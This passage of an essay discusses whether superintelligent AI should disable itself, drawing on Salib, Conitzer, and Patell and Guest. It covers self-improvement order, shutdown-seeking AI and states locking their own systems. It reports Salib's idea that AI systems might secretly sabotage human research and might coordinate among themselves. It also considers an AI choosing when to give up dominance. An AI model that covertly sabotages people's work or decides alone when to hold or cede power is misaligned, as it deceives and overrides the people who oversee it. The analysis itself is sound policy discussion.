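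Salib thinks the outcome depends on the order in which AI systems become able to recognize this danger, improve themselves and align the improved systems. Recognizing the danger seems easiest, since most people can do it. Far fewer can improve the best AI systems, and nobody has solved alignment. An AI at roughly human level would therefore understand the danger and refuse to improve itself until it had solved alignment. If alignment turned out to be easier than this order implies, people would probably solve it soon as well.

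Salib predicted that AI progress would pause at roughly human level, at least if AI systems could decide. Progress has continued since 2024, but people have been directing it, so this is weak evidence against his prediction. His argument also assumes that AI systems could agree not to race one another, perhaps by showing each other their code.

Readers of Salib's shorter version on the AI Alignment Forum pointed out that an AI could become more capable without creating a new AI whose goals might differ from its own. It could run on faster chips, add a calculator or a search engine, or make copies of itself and delete them after each task. Salib replied that such changes carry less risk but would probably not transform what the AI could do. He also doubted that anyone could be certain which changes were safe.

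These objections matter even more for regrowth. A superintelligence that had deleted its knowledge of chemistry could relearn it from a textbook without transforming itself. Salib's argument is stronger for an AI that had destroyed so much of itself that it would have to train a new system from scratch, because the new system might not share its goals. If it had kept a backup, it would know more about what it was restoring. The restored version might have the same values as the agent that chose to disable itself, in which case it might well disable itself again.

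An AI that fears powerful systems may still interfere with people. Salib suggests that AI systems might secretly sabotage human research to stop people from building more capable ones. He presents this as possibly good news for human survival, but it would be a serious failure for an AI that had given up its power so that people could govern themselves.

### What other people would lose

Conitzer describes a shutdown-seeking AI that fails to shut itself down for a long time. Meanwhile, it helps with so many things that people come to depend on it, perhaps for their survival. Then it finds a way to switch itself off.

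People could go back to an earlier, slightly less capable model if the damage was not too sudden. But if the AI was able to shut itself down because something in the world had changed, such as the publication of a new discovery, earlier models might be able to do the same. People might also have lost the skills that the AI had replaced. If AI had diagnosed every illness for twenty years, few doctors would ever have made a diagnosis without its help.

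An AI that chose when to give up its power could give notice and hand over its work gradually. It could teach people to run the power grid and watch them do it for a few years before it left. That would reduce the harm, but it would also prolong the AI's dominance, and it might always have another reason to stay. If people never became able to manage without the AI, it would have to choose between their freedom and their safety. In that situation, there is a stronger case for the forum participant's view that a superintelligence might have an obligation not to disable itself irreversibly.

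Self-disablement can also leave people without protection from others. Patell and Guest discuss "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. If these made up most of the American arsenal, rivals would have less reason to fear a first strike. But a rival that could fool the sensors might attack while the weapons stayed locked. Countries that relied on the United States for defence would also be exposed, whether or not they had agreed to the plan.

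A superintelligence that disabled itself would leave people in a similar position if someone else then built a less friendly one. It could leave defensive tools behind, but people could use many of them to attack one another. It could also wait to disable itself until the danger had passed, but it might have to wait indefinitely, since people could always build another superintelligence.

The remaining problem is that nobody may be able to correct a mistake. If an automatic switch has a 1% chance of a false alarm each year, the chance of at least one false alarm in thirty years is about 26%. A false alarm might shut down a country's military data centres during a real crisis. Patell and Guest consider adding an override, like the Security Council vote that could stop sanctions on Iran from returning. But a dominant state might use it to escape punishment.

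Their solution to the succession problem has a similar drawback. Being able to change an AI's goals is one of the main protections against accidents, and a guarantee that every generation passes on would weaken that protection by design. If the people who designed the guarantee chose its principles badly or had bad intentions, later generations might be unable to remove those principles. The same technique could be used to make AI serve a dictator permanently, rather than respect other countries' sovereignty.

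A state could limit the damage from mistakes by locking its systems for a fixed period instead of destroying them. If a false alarm shut down its data centres, the state would get them back after, say, two years. But an aggressive state would also know that the lock was temporary, and might accept two years without its data centres in exchange for dominating its rivals.
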